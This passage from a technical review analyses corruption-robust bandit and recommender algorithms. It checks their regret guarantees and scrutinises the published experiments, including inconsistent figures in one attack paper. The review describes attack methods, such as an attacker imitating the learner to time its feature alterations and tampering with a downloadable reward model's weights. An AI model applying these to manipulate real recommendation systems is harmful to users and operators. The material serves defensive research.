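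Qi and colleagues write that $1/\beta$ has an upper bound independent of $T$ when the contexts lie close to a low-dimensional part of the kernel's feature space. This is hard to reconcile with the example of the favourite, where repeated showings all lie in a single direction and $\beta$ still falls like $\kappa/\sqrt T$. Making $\lambda$ grow in proportion to $T$ would keep $\beta$ from shrinking, but the clean term would then also grow in proportion to $T$ for a fixed $S$, because it contains $S\sqrt\lambda\sqrt{T\tilde d}$.

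Since $\beta$ depends on $\kappa$, the balance between the corruption term and the clean term also changes. For the favourite, with $\beta=\kappa/\sqrt T$, the corruption term is $C\tilde d\kappa\sqrt T$. It equals the clean term at $\kappa=1/\sqrt C$, where each is $\tilde d\sqrt{CT}$. With $C=25$ and $T=10{,}000$, $\kappa$ is $0.2$ and the two terms total $1{,}000\,\tilde d$. CW-OFUL's bound for a linear problem with the same known $C$ is only $125\,d$.

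All this concerns the guarantee. R-NeuralUCB may have much lower regret than its theorem promises, and a sharper proof might avoid $\beta$ altogether.

### The linear lower bound applies to neural learners

The theorem for R-NeuralUCB covers any reward function, including linear ones, so the two-worlds attack also works against it. Qi and colleagues accept that the known-$C$ bound of order $dC$ applies to their setting too. They argue that their theorem is consistent with the result for unknown $C$, because the effective dimension may grow with $T$ and raise their bound to order $T$.

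That can happen with changing contexts, but not in the two worlds, which repeat the same $d$ contexts in every round. The kernel matrix then has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, so $\tilde d$ can't grow much beyond $d$. The size $S$ and the smallest eigenvalue for distinct contexts don't change with $T$ either. If both results are correct, $\beta$ must account for the difference.

For a fixed $\kappa$, R-NeuralUCB's clean regret in these worlds is of order $d\sqrt T$, so about $\sqrt T$ units of corruption must be able to force regret of order $T$. Setting $C=\sqrt T$ in the theorem gives

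$$d\sqrt T+\frac{d\sqrt T}{\beta}\ \gtrsim\ T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\beta\ \lesssim\ \frac{d}{\sqrt T}.$$

With ten films and 10,000 rounds, $\beta$ can't stay above about 0.1. The direct calculation gave a limit of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, or about 0.03, so the theorem is consistent with the lower bound. But the short form in the paper's introduction, which omits $1/\beta$, can't hold for these worlds, because it would bound regret at order $d\sqrt T$ where He and colleagues prove that regret must grow in proportion to $T$.

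R-NeuralUCB's tolerance therefore has the same limit as a linear learner's. If it learns at the usual rate on honest data, some attacks of order $\sqrt T$ units can ruin it, even though its formula doesn't contain $C$. Qi and colleagues tested it with $C=2{,}000$ and $C=4{,}000$ over 10,000 rounds, or 20 and 40 times $\sqrt T$. Good results at those levels can't come from a guarantee against every attacker.

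### Very wide networks and full training

In Theorem 5.6 the required width grows with powers of $T$, $1/\kappa$ and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue for distinct contexts. One of the error terms for a single round is of order

$$C\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\;t^{7/6}\lambda^{-1/6}L^5.$$

With two layers, $\lambda=1$ and $C=100$, this term falls below 1 in round 10,000 only once the width $m$ reaches about $10^{49}$. Qi and colleagues used 200 units. The condition doesn't require knowing $C$ exactly, because $C$ is at most $T$ when expected rewards stay between 0 and 1.

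A network of ordinary size also can't represent every reward function, and Ye and colleagues count the resulting error as corruption. By that count, an error of 0.01 per round adds up to 100 over 10,000 rounds, which is all that a tolerance of $\sqrt T$ allows.

The number of training steps must be at least of order $TL/\lambda$. For 10,000 rounds, two layers and $\lambda=0.001$, a value used in the paper's experiments, this is 20 million steps for each candidate in each round. The experiments use a warm start and take only a few training steps.

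Finally, the theorem depends on rescaling $\alpha$ in every round. According to Qi and colleagues, a fixed $\alpha=1$ would add a term of order $\sqrt{T\tilde d/\beta}$ to the bound even without corruption. With $\tilde d=10$, $\beta=0.005$ and 10,000 rounds, that is about 4,500. Their experiments used a tuned $\alpha$ instead.

### Only the rewards may be false

These guarantees assume that the recorded contexts are true. Qi and colleagues let an adversary choose which items appear in the pool, including exact copies. However, the learner must still see each item's real features, and the reward function must stay the same. A context attack like that of Garcelon and colleagues violates the first requirement. RobustBandit can treat such an attack as a reward attack, but only because it assumes linear rewards.

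Action attacks fit the model better. If the attacker shows the western (0.3) when the learner picked the drama (0.8), the learner receives on average 0.5 less reward than the drama would have earned. In the theorems, this can count as 0.5 units of reward corruption. But regret is calculated from the film the learner picked, so it does not include the viewer's loss from seeing the western.

The theorems cover feedback from fake accounts only in part. They assume that each round has one reward, for the item that the learner chose. An injected rating for an item that nobody was shown doesn't belong to any round, so the corruption level doesn't count it and the bounds don't cover its effect.

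When Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had proved a matching lower bound for general neural rewards. The linear result gives a minimum, but the unavoidable loss may be larger for richer reward functions. They cite results for kernel learners in which this loss depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, the loss from corruption is at least of order $C(\log T)^{d/2}$. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the lower bound contains a power of $T$. Qi and colleagues expect the loss in the neural case to depend similarly on the neural tangent kernel. Until someone works this out, it is unclear how far a better algorithm could narrow the gap between the neural and linear guarantees.

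## Tests with corruption that follows a fixed rule

R-NeuralUCB's guarantee is uninformative at high corruption and doesn't cover networks of ordinary size, so the case for using it depends largely on experiments. Qi and colleagues compared it with NeuralUCB-WGD and four other learners on three public data sets. They used a fixed rule to falsify some of the rewards the learners received, but calculated regret from the true rewards.

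### Data, baselines and rules

Each test ran for 10,000 rounds with 10 arms per round. For MovieLens, Qi and colleagues kept the 5,000 films and 10,000 users with the most reviews. Each context includes twenty numbers that summarise the user's past ratings and twenty that give the film's scores on descriptive tags. The reward is the user's rating of the film, scaled to between 0 and 1.

In the Amazon test, each arm is one user's review of one product. The context comes from the review's text, and the reward is the review's star rating. A real recommender can't read a user's review before the user has tried the product, so this test is closer to predicting a rating from text than to recommendation. On MNIST, the learner earns a reward of 1 for naming the right digit and 0 otherwise.

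The baselines were LinUCB, CW-OFUL, NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling. All the neural learners had two layers and 200 hidden units.

The corruption rule differed between data sets:

- On MovieLens, the rule exaggerates a rating with a probability of 20% or 50%. A reward of 0.5 or more becomes 1, and a lower one becomes 0.
- On Amazon, the rule acts with the same probabilities but in the opposite direction. A reward of 0.5 or more becomes 0, and a lower one becomes 1.
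- On MNIST, the rule changes the image's label in 2,000 or 4,000 randomly chosen rounds. Digit $k$ becomes $9-k$, so calling a 2 a 7 earns 1 and calling it a 2 earns 0.

### What each rule does to the average reward

Suppose an item's true reward is $h$ and the rule applies with probability $p$. On MovieLens, the recorded reward averages $(1-p)h+p$ if $h$ is at least 0.5 and $(1-p)h$ otherwise. On Amazon, the $p$ is added only when $h$ is below 0.5.

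| True reward | MovieLens rule, 20% | MovieLens rule, 50% | Amazon rule, 20% | Amazon rule, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The MovieLens rule never changes the order of the films, so a learner with no defence that learned the recorded averages perfectly would still show the best film. But the rule makes learning harder because it shrinks the differences between good films and adds scatter. It also creates a jump at 0.5 that a linear formula fits badly, which may explain part of the neural learners' advantage in this test. The test mainly measures how well a learner handles distorted ratings that still rank the films correctly.

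The Amazon rule can reverse the order of two items. Items with true rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 appear to have rewards of 0.64 and 0.36 at 20% corruption, which keeps them in the right order, but 0.40 and 0.60 at 50%, which reverses them. For two items on opposite sides of 0.5 whose true rewards differ by $g$, the order reverses once the corruption rate $p$ exceeds $g/(1+g)$. This threshold is 37.5% for rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 but only about 17% for 0.6 and 0.4, so 20% corruption already reverses some pairs.

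The MNIST rule narrows the gap in average reward between the correct answer and the wrong one, but the correct answer still earns more. When the rule changes 2,000 labels, answering "2" to an image of a 2 earns 0.8 on average, and answering "7" earns 0.2. With 4,000 changed labels, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4.

### What a defence can recover from rewards alone

Under the Amazon rule at 50%, a learner that fits its feedback better will choose worse items. Uncertainty weights can't correct this. Every recorded reward for the item worth 0.8 has an expected value of 0.40, and so does any weighted average of those rewards if the weights don't depend on which rewards are false. Lower weights only slow the learner's move towards the bad items.

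Using the median rating instead of the average would help at 20% corruption. Four out of five ratings of the item worth 0.6 are honest, so its median rating is 0.6 even though its average has fallen below that of the item worth 0.4. At 50%, the median fails too, because false ratings are as common as honest ones. The method also needs many ratings of the same item from similar viewers, which a contextual recommender often doesn't have.

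Even the median does not help when the feedback is clicks. Suppose 80% of viewers would click on an item and a rule inverts each response with probability 20%. The recorded click rate is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. The record looks exactly like that of an item with uncorrupted feedback and a click rate of 68%, so no calculation on these clicks alone can tell the two apart. To recover the true rate, a defence needs other information, such as verified ratings or knowledge of the rule.

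*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for ranked lists that has the same limit. The filter divides an item's clicks into blocks, takes the majority result in each, and converts the share of blocks with a majority of clicks back into a click rate. The damage stays small if false clicks dominate only a few blocks, but if they occur at random across all blocks, the filter estimates 68%, the same as an ordinary average.

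### Results for the neural learners

R-NeuralUCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB-WGD on all three data sets and at both corruption levels. Both algorithms did better than the ordinary neural learners, which generally did better than the linear ones. On MNIST, the two robust learners' lead over the ordinary neural learners grew when the number of changed labels rose from 2,000 to 4,000.

On Amazon, the differences shrank at 50% corruption, and regret reached about 8,000. Qi and colleagues say that this setting is much harder, but the reversal of the averages is a more specific explanation. A regret of 8,000 means an average loss of 0.8 per round, so the items shown were worth at most 0.2 on average. Such losses would be expected if the learner had come to prefer bad items, but they could also occur if the pools had very few good items. A baseline that chooses at random would help separate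 these two explanations, but the experiments don't include one.

They also have no run with uncorrupted rewards, so we can't tell how much of R-NeuralUCB's lead comes from resisting false feedback and how much from learning faster in general. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) shows why such a run matters. It tests linear learners with 10 features under a rule that reverses the sign of the expected reward until the corruption reaches 100 units. When the noise had heavy tails, the regret of GAdaOFUL, an earlier robust algorithm, grew almost in proportion to time with or without corruption, so the false rewards weren't the main cause.

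Qi and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ and $\nu$ for their own algorithms on MNIST with 2,000 changed labels. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the network near its starting weights, and $\nu$ controls exploration. The table gives the regret and its standard deviation.

| Setting varied | NeuralUCB-WGD | R-NeuralUCB |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 3,244 ± 95 | 2,933 ± 101 |
| $\lambda=0.01$ | 2,782 ± 90 | 2,501 ± 93 |
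| $\lambda=0.001$ | 2,156 ± 105 | 1,989 ± 67 |
| $\lambda=0.0001$ | 2,103 ± 119 | 2,127 ± 92 |
| $\nu=1$ | 2,510 ± 102 | 2,793 ± 104 |
| $\nu=0.5$ | 2,154 ± 121 | 2,163 ± 88 |
| $\nu=0.1$ | 2,103 ± 119 | 1,989 ± 67 |
| $\nu=0.05$ | 2,278 ± 85 | 2,197 ± 65 |

R-NeuralUCB has lower regret than NeuralUCB-WGD in five of the eight rows. When each algorithm uses its best settings, R-NeuralUCB's regret is lower by 114, or about 5%, which is less than NeuralUCB-WGD's standard deviation. How convincing this difference is depends on the number of runs. It would be about 1.4 standard errors with three runs per algorithm and about 2.6 with ten.

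The choice of settings matters more than the choice between the two algorithms. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 increases R-NeuralUCB's regret by 47%. At $\nu=1$, its regret is 283 higher than NeuralUCB-WGD's. Qi and colleagues recommend a grid search and used one to tune the learners for their comparison. A service under attack would find this difficult because it can't calculate its true regret, and the settings that earn the most recorded reward may be those that fit the false ratings most closely.

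### RobustBandit against two reward attacks

Ding and colleagues tested RobustBandit for a million rounds with 20 arms, 10 features and an attack budget of 100 units, and averaged the results over ten runs. They used simulated data, a smaller MovieLens collection with 943 users and 1,682 films, and the 2,042 Netflix titles with more than 10,000 ratings.

In the last two tests, Ding and colleagues drew the rewards from a linear formula instead of using the stored ratings directly. They used the ratings to calculate feature vectors for films and users, then averaged the vectors of 100 users to get the true coefficients. The learner's assumption of linear rewards was therefore correct by design. Qi and colleagues used actual ratings as rewards, which made their task harder in this respect.

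One attack rule replaces the reward with noise around zero. The other lowers it to 0.01 below the expected reward of the worst item. Both act only when the learner shows one of the ten best items, and they stop when the budget runs out. They respond to the learner's current choice but not to what it has learned.

RobustBandit had lower regret than LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and a greedy learner on all three data sets and under both rules. The version that never restarts did even better in every test. Restarting apparently did more harm by discarding honest data than good by removing false ratings.

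The results don't confirm the theorem, because the theorem predicts nothing at these settings. Without constants and logarithms, RobustBandit's regret bound is

$$\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}\,C\,T^{1/4},$$

which is about 10 million for this test. Regret over a million rounds can't exceed one million.

The attack was also small and easy to detect. Most expected rewards in the simulated data lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so 100 units of corruption can push about 180 ratings to near zero, or 0.02% of the feedback. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a simple check for unusually low rewards would have caught most of these. The second rule is harder to detect because its false rewards are close to the true rewards of a bad item. Both rules change only rewards, so they don't test RobustBandit's claimed protection against altered contexts, which is still supported only by its proof.

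### Finding corrupt users

Wang and colleagues tested their clustering learner, RCLUB-WCU, and its detector, OCCUD, over a million rounds. In the simulated data, 1,000 users formed ten clusters, and 100 of the users were corrupt. For the first 20,000 rounds, a fixed rule reversed the sign of the expected reward whenever a corrupt user arrived. After that, all users gave honest feedback.

The other tests used MovieLens, Amazon and Yelp, with vectors fitted to the stored ratings. The Yelp data came with labels for corrupt users. On Amazon, users counted as corrupt if other customers had found fewer than 20% of their reviews helpful, and on MovieLens Wang and colleagues selected the corrupt users themselves. The false feedback on all three datasets came from the same artificial rule, even where the labels were real.

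They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random corrupt user as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data | Users | Share corrupt | False ratings per corrupt user | AUC after 200,000 rounds | AUC after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1,000 | 10% | about 20 | 0.599 | 0.855 |
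| MovieLens | 1,000 | 10% | about 20 | 0.650 | 0.850 |
| Amazon | 1,400 | 3.5% | about 14 | 0.639 | 0.840 |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 30.9% | about 10 | 0.452 | 0.628 |

A simpler detector, which uses only robust estimates but knows how many users are corrupt, ended between 0.49 and 0.52.

OCCUD kept improving long after the last false rating. This is surprising because a corrupt user's 20 false ratings make up 10% of that user's feedback after 200,000 rounds but only 2% after a million, and their effect on the estimate for that user shrinks faster than the noise does. The improvement probably came from better clusters rather than from clearer evidence against the corrupt users.

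A detector with an AUC of 0.84 would still falsely accuse many users when few are corrupt. Suppose the suspicion scores of honest and corrupt Amazon users follow normal distributions with equal spread. A threshold that catches half of the 49 corrupt users would also flag about 8% of the 1,351 honest ones, or 108 people. About four out of five flagged users would be honest.

RCLUB-WCU had the lowest regret in every test. CW-OFUL and LinUCB were among the worst algorithms when they used a single set of coefficients for all users, since this ignored differences in taste. The clearest evidence that uncertainty weights help is that CW-OFUL beat LinUCB when both learned separately for each user. Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the attack from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds on Amazon and Yelp. Longer attacks increased every algorithm's regret, but they affected RCLUB-WCU less than they affected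 two clustering algorithms without a defence.

The timing of the false feedback favours the weights, because it all arrives in the first rounds, when they discount ratings most.

### Newer tests with linear and ranking learners

Later fixed-rule tests have mostly covered linear learners and ranked lists. *Learning to Attack* (2026), which uses adaptive attacks, still cites only one defence built for the neural learners it targets.

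*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) includes a run without corruption, which the neural tests lack. Its learners have to earn rewards without exhausting limited resources. The rule lowers the reward of one action by 0.2 and raises its recorded use of two resources by 0.1 each, only when that action is the best one. Over 20,000 rounds without corruption, the robust learner and the ordinary one both lost 0.756% of the achievable reward. With 1,000 falsified rounds, the robust learner lost 1.333% and the ordinary one lost 2.008%, so the robust learner avoided a little over half of the extra loss. Part of this reduction may come from extra exploration, since the allowance for corruption also widens the robust learner's confidence intervals. Running it with the same allowance on uncorrupted data would help check this.

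In tests of ranking algorithms, results can depend heavily on which algorithms are compared. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) introduced CascadeRAC and CascadeRKC, which outperformed the algorithms they were compared with on MovieLens, Yelp and Yandex search data. On MovieLens, some algorithms with no defence against corruption also did reasonably well. Later that year, Ghaffari and colleagues reported that their method had 91.6% less regret than CascadeRAC after 40,000 rounds.

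Ghaffari and colleagues also adapted BARBAR to ranked lists. In theory, this version's regret grows more slowly with corruption than that of their own method, but in the tests their method had 98.41% less regret than the BARBAR version and 97.35% less than a learner with no defence. If both figures come from the same runs, the BARBAR version did worse than the learner with no defence. They blame the BARBAR version's long epochs, which delay updates.

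### The same budget under another rule

These tests measure average regret under a stated rule, and another fixed rule with the same amount of corruption can give a different result. On MNIST, each digit appears about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds. The original rule spreads 2,000 false labels over all ten digits, and the right answer still has the higher average reward for every digit. Another rule could relabel 60% of the 2s, 3s and 4s, which takes only 1,800 changes. For a 2, the answer "7" would then earn 0.6 on average and "2" only 0.4. A learner that fits this feedback well would misname nearly all 3,000 images of these three digits.

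This also explains how learners can do well at corruption levels where the theorems give no guarantee. About $\sqrt T$ units of corruption can make a learner fail if an attacker places them carefully, and most of the tests used far more.

| Test | Rounds $T$ | Approximate corruption | $\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens rule, 20% / 50% | 10,000 | 400 / 1,000 | 100 |
| Amazon rule, 20% / 50% | 10,000 | 1,600 / 4,000 | 100 |
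| MNIST rule | 10,000 | up to 2,000 / 4,000 | 100 |
| Corrupt users, simulation | 1,000,000 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 1,000 |
| RobustBandit | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The MovieLens and Amazon rows assume true rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. The MNIST figures are upper limits because a changed label affects the reward only if the learner chooses the true digit or the false one. The 10,000-round tests contain more corruption than He and colleagues' guarantee for CW-OFUL allows when $C$ is unknown.

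When corruption follows a rule that doesn't depend on what the learner does, most of the changes it makes have little effect. For example, Zeng and colleagues' fake ratings had almost no effect when they arrived at random times. A defence that withstands thousands of random changes may therefore still fail against a few dozen well-timed ones.

Tests on stored ratings also leave out some user behavior. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so a data set contains few ratings of films they would have avoided. The users in these tests never leave after a run of bad recommendations, and no fake accounts join.

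## Tests with attackers that adapt to the learner

AdvBandit, the context attack by Telikani and Gandomi, monitors the learner and alters contexts only in rounds where this is likely to work. Its experiments are useful here because they include R-NeuralUCB and RobustBandit, but several of the reported results contradict each other.

### How AdvBandit learns from the learner's choices

The attacker sits between the service's data and the learner. In each round it sees the true features of all the candidates and the item that the learner picks. It sees neither the ratings nor the learner's network. The context attack by Garcelon and colleagues could calculate LinUCB's next choice from its internal state, but AdvBandit has to predict it, and does so in four steps:

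1. It first watches without interfering and trains its own network to imitate the learner. For each item, this network estimates a reward and an uncertainty and adds them up, as a UCB learner would. The attacker retrains it regularly because the learner keeps changing.
2. In each later round, it estimates how likely an attack is to succeed, how much reward is at stake and how normal the altered features would look. The weakest of these three scores counts most, and the attacker acts only in the most promising rounds.
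3. It takes the item with the lowest estimated reward as its target and calculates small feature changes that would make the imitation choose that item.
4. The calculation balances the attack's effect against looking normal and against changing abruptly from one attack to the next. A second bandit, on the attacker's side, learns which balance works best.

Most of the attack's effect comes from imitating the learner and choosing when to attack. In one set of tests against R-NeuralUCB, random feature changes in 200 rounds left the learner with a regret of 134. Regret was 312 when the attacker tried 500 random changes on its imitation of the learner and used the best one, and 673 when it used the full calculation. When the attacker used the full calculation in randomly chosen rounds, regret fell to 289.

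AdvBandit needs no access to the model, but it must be able to rewrite features on their way to the learner, which takes far more access than opening fake accounts. Telikani and Gandomi are also unclear about what the second bandit learns from. They describe its feedback in one place as whether the learner picked the target, which the attacker can see, and in another as the learner's regret under the true contexts, which the attacker can't calculate without the rewards.

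### Five learners and 200 attacked rounds

The tests used restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens, and Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds with ten candidates per round, and the standard attack altered 200 rounds, or 4%. For Yelp and MovieLens, the context was ten numbers for the user and ten for the item, and the attacker could change each number by up to 0.3.

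These are the success rates on Yelp:

| Learner | Successful attacks | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 78.8% | 158 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 76.6% | 153 |
| Neural Thompson Sampling | 66.0% | 132 |
| RobustBandit | 58.2% | 116 |
| R-NeuralUCB | 53.4% | 107 |

Comparing R-NeuralUCB with NeuralUCB is most informative because they use the same kind of network. R-NeuralUCB, the defended version, withstood about 51 more of the 200 attacks, but more than half still succeeded against it. RobustBandit is harder to judge because it is a linear learner, and linear learners may be harder to mislead than networks. LinUCB was not tested for comparison, so the results don't show how much RobustBandit's defence contributes.

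Neural Thompson Sampling has no defence against corruption, yet attacks on it failed more often than attacks on NeuralUCB. Its choices are partly random, so even an attacker with a perfect copy of the learner can't predict them all.

The 4.8-point gap between RobustBandit and R-NeuralUCB is small. If the rounds were independent, the difference between two single runs of 200 attacks would have a standard error of 5 points. Averaging over ten runs would reduce the error to 1.6 points.

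Telikani and Gandomi also define a successful attack in two ways. In their main analysis the learner has to pick the attacker's target, but elsewhere any move away from the best item counts, which would include the learner's ordinary mistakes. The run with random feature changes had a success rate of 15%, so these mistakes could account for a noticeable part of the reported success rates.

### Why false features get past a reward defence

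An altered context causes damage at two points, and uncertainty weights act only on the second. Suppose each film has one feature and its true reward is 0.8 times that feature. The feature is 1 for the drama, 0.75 for the comedy and 0.375 for the western, so their rewards are the usual 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The learner has only honest data, knows the coefficient exactly and has almost no exploration bonus left.

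The attacker now lowers the drama's feature by 0.3 and raises the comedy's by 0.3. The learner calculates a reward of 0.56 for the drama and 0.84 for the comedy, so it shows the comedy. Its memory contains nothing false for a weight to discount. More cautious estimates wouldn't help either. If the learner's coefficient were 0.4 instead of 0.8, all its estimates would be half as large and the comedy would still be ahead.

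The second kind of damage comes after the choice. The viewer honestly rates the comedy 0.6, but the learner stores this rating with a feature of 1.05. As in Ding and colleagues' analysis of altered contexts, this acts like a false rating, in this case one that is 0.24 too low. Uncertainty weights can limit its effect.

The attack was also large by the standards of the guarantees. If the contexts have length 1, as the theory for neural learners assumes, each of the 20 features typically has a size of about 0.22, so a change of 0.3 can reverse its sign. Changing all 20 features of all ten items by 0.3 in 200 rounds adds up to about 2,700 units of corruption by Ding and colleagues' measure. With that much corruption, RobustBandit's regret bound for 5,000 rounds is in the millions, so the attack's success doesn't contradict the theorem. This is also true if the attacker changes only one item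 per round, as Telikani and Gandomi describe in one passage.

### The learner's task was to find bad restaurants

On Yelp and MovieLens, the learner earned a reward of 1 for picking an item that the user had rated below two stars and 0 for anything else. Each pool had one such item and nine with better ratings, so a successful attack made the learner show an item that the user liked more. The Disin test was similar, with one fake article and nine real ones in each pool and a reward for picking the fake.

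The learning problem is still legitimate, since an algorithm that can learn to find disliked items could learn to find popular ones. But a real pool usually has several items that the user would like about equally, and the design removes this feature, which matters for attacks. An attacker can easily make the learner swap two such items, and the user hardly notices. In this test, every mistake adds exactly 1 to the regret, so the regret doesn't show how much a typical attack would harm a user choosing between ordinary films.

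There is also some doubt about the data. Disin articles have 300 features each in the description of the set-up but 8 in the results, and parts of the text call this data set synthetic.

### The success condition points the wrong way

Telikani and Gandomi give a condition under which an attack is certain to succeed. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in reward between the best item and the target, $\epsilon$ the largest change to a feature, and $L$ a number such that changing every feature by up to $\epsilon$ changes the true reward by at most $L\epsilon$. They define the *attackability margin* as

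$$\alpha=\Delta-2L\epsilon$$

and state that the attack succeeds whenever $\alpha$ is larger than the imitation's error plus the learner's exploration bonus. The attack would then work best when the target is much worse than the best item.

The film example shows that this is backwards. There, $L=0.8$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, so $2L\epsilon=0.48$.

| Target | True gap $\Delta$ | Margin $\alpha$ | Drama's lowest estimate | Target's highest estimate | Can the attack work? |
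|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.56 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Western | 0.5 | +0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 | No |

According to the condition, an attack promoting the western is guaranteed to succeed when the imitation is perfect and there is no bonus, but the attacker can't raise the western's estimate above the drama's. The attacker can lower the best item's estimate by at most $L\epsilon$ and raise the target's by at most $L\epsilon$. If the true gap is larger than $2L\epsilon$, a learner that knows the reward function still picks the best item. A positive margin therefore guarantees that the attack fails against such a learner.

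The error affects the main theorem, a lower bound on the learner's regret that grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The proof uses the condition to limit the attacker's losses from failed attacks, so the theorem has no valid proof as it stands. The attack can still work, because real learners have imperfect estimates and a network can be steep enough for small feature changes to matter. In the Yelp test, where the gap is always 1, changing an otherwise accurate learner's choice requires $2L\epsilon\ge1$, so its network's $L$ must be at least 1.67.

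The analysis of how well the imitation keeps up with the learner treats NeuralUCB and R-NeuralUCB as if they chose items at random, with higher scores only making a choice more likely. But a UCB learner always picks the item with the highest score, so a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can switch its choice from one item to the other. The analysis also requires the attacker to retrain at intervals of order $\sqrt T$ or shorter. Telikani and Gandomi write that their interval of 100 rounds is well below $\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx70.7$, but 100 is larger than 70.7.

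### Five regret figures for one experiment

For R-NeuralUCB on Yelp, with 5,000 rounds and 200 attacks, the tables give five different results:

| What the table compares | R-NeuralUCB's regret |
|---|---|
| Parts of the attack | 673 ± 52 |
| Number of weights that the attacker tunes | 573 ± 52 |
| Number of attacked rounds | 393 |
| Amount of data for the imitation | 684 |
| Computing cost | 616 |

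The first and fourth could differ by chance. The step from 673 to 393 is more than five times the stated spread.

The regret of 673 printed for AdvBandit's own method of choosing which rounds to attack seems to be a misprint for 573. The same table lists the regret per attack for several methods. Most of these entries match the regret and number of attacks beside them, but AdvBandit's fits a regret of 573. The text on the choice of features also cites 573 where the table has 673. In another test, an attacker given the true reward function caused a regret of 628. An attacker that has to learn this function from observation would be expected to do somewhat worse, which is consistent with 573 but not 673.

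This doesn't explain 393. The figures in that table also can't be only the regret that the attack adds, because ordinary regret would then be $673-393=280$, which is more than the *total* regret of 134 in the run with random feature changes.

AdvBandit's claimed advantage over older attacks depends on which of its two reported regrets is correct, 393 or 616. According to the summary of the results, its effect is 2.8 times that of other attacks, but in the table that reports 393, the best rival causes a regret of 231, a ratio of only 1.7. Most of the disagreement between the tables comes from AdvBandit's own figures, since the attack based on Ma and colleagues' work has similar regrets in both, 219 and 211. The rivals also appear to be new versions that alter contexts, whereas Liu and Lai's original attack swaps items and Ma and colleagues' original changes stored rewards.

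The success rates are also inconsistent. The rate for attacks on R-NeuralUCB is 53.4% in the comparison of learners but 42% in the tables on the attack's design. In a remark, Telikani and Gandomi give 57.8% for NeuralUCB and 41% for RobustBandit, instead of 78.8% and 58.2%, though they cite the same figure as their source. Attacks succeed less often on R-NeuralUCB than on NeuralUCB in both sets of numbers, by 25 points in one and 16 in the other. The order of R-NeuralUCB and RobustBandit changes between the two sets, so there is no good reason to call either of them more robust than the other.

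### What 200 attacks can cost

Each wrong choice adds 1 to the regret, so the 200 attacked rounds themselves can add at most 200. With 42% of the attacks succeeding, they add 84. Most of the regret of 673 must therefore come from the other 4,800 rounds.

Part of the regret is ordinary regret from exploration. The random-change run's total of 134 also includes ordinary regret, so this part is unlikely to be much higher than that. This leaves about 540, of which at most 200 comes directly from the attacked rounds. The other 340 or more would have to be lasting damage, meaning mistakes in later rounds caused by false records in the learner's memory. For the lower figure of 393, the weakest attack in that table left a total regret of only 36, so the same reasoning gives at least 157 of lasting damage.

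A successful attack could plausibly do lasting damage, because the learner shows an item with promising features, receives no reward and then predicts a lower reward for those features. But 84 such records are few. With a regret of 673, the learner picked the right item about 4,300 times, so only about 2% of its records for promising items would be false, lowering the average reward of such items from 1 to 0.98. False records could do more harm if they arrived early or concentrated on one kind of item. Checking this would require a direct test, such as repeating each run with the same users and items but no attack, then comparing the regret in the rounds that the attacker did not target.

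The run in which AdvBandit attacked every round makes the figures even harder to trust. With a success rate of 51%, the learner must have picked a wrong item about 2,300 times, each adding 1 to regret, even if the attacks began only after 400 rounds of watching. But the reported regret is 721. Either regret or success must be defined differently in this table, so the split between direct and lasting damage isn't reliable either.

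### The defended learners are not quite the published ones

The published R-NeuralUCB, by Qi and colleagues, weights past ratings by uncertainty alone. Telikani and Gandomi describe the version they attacked as a NeuralUCB network with a *trust weight* and a trust threshold of 0.1. Their attacker models trust as low when the reward estimate responds unusually to an item's features, so the trust weight acts as a filter for abnormal inputs that the published algorithm doesn't have.

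The two versions also weight past choices differently. Qi and colleagues' version adds up the gradients of all past choices, whereas the attacked version uses a moving average that keeps 95% of the old value at each update. If it updates every round, a gradient from 100 rounds ago has only 0.6% of its original influence, so the learner treats an item it hasn't shown recently almost as if it were new.

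When the attacker stopped trying to look normal and avoid abrupt changes, the regret it caused fell from 573 to 245. If the tested version's trust filter was responsible for this drop, more than half of AdvBandit's effect depended on getting past a mechanism that the published R-NeuralUCB doesn't have. The published version might do worse because it has no filter to stop crude attacks, or better because its separate training for each candidate could make its choices harder to imitate.

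The version of RobustBandit in the analysis of AdvBandit may also differ from Ding and colleagues' original. It picks items at random according to their accumulated rewards, whereas the original uses such a random draw only to set the exploration bonus.

### Changing the reward model before learning starts

An attacker who can predict what a learner will do can also adapt to it before it runs. Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits*, study bandits that look for the best of several image generators, each of which is an arm. The learner works through a stored collection of images, and a *reward model*, often one that anyone can download, scores each image in place of a human. The attacker has the same images and changes the reward model's weights once, before the learner starts.

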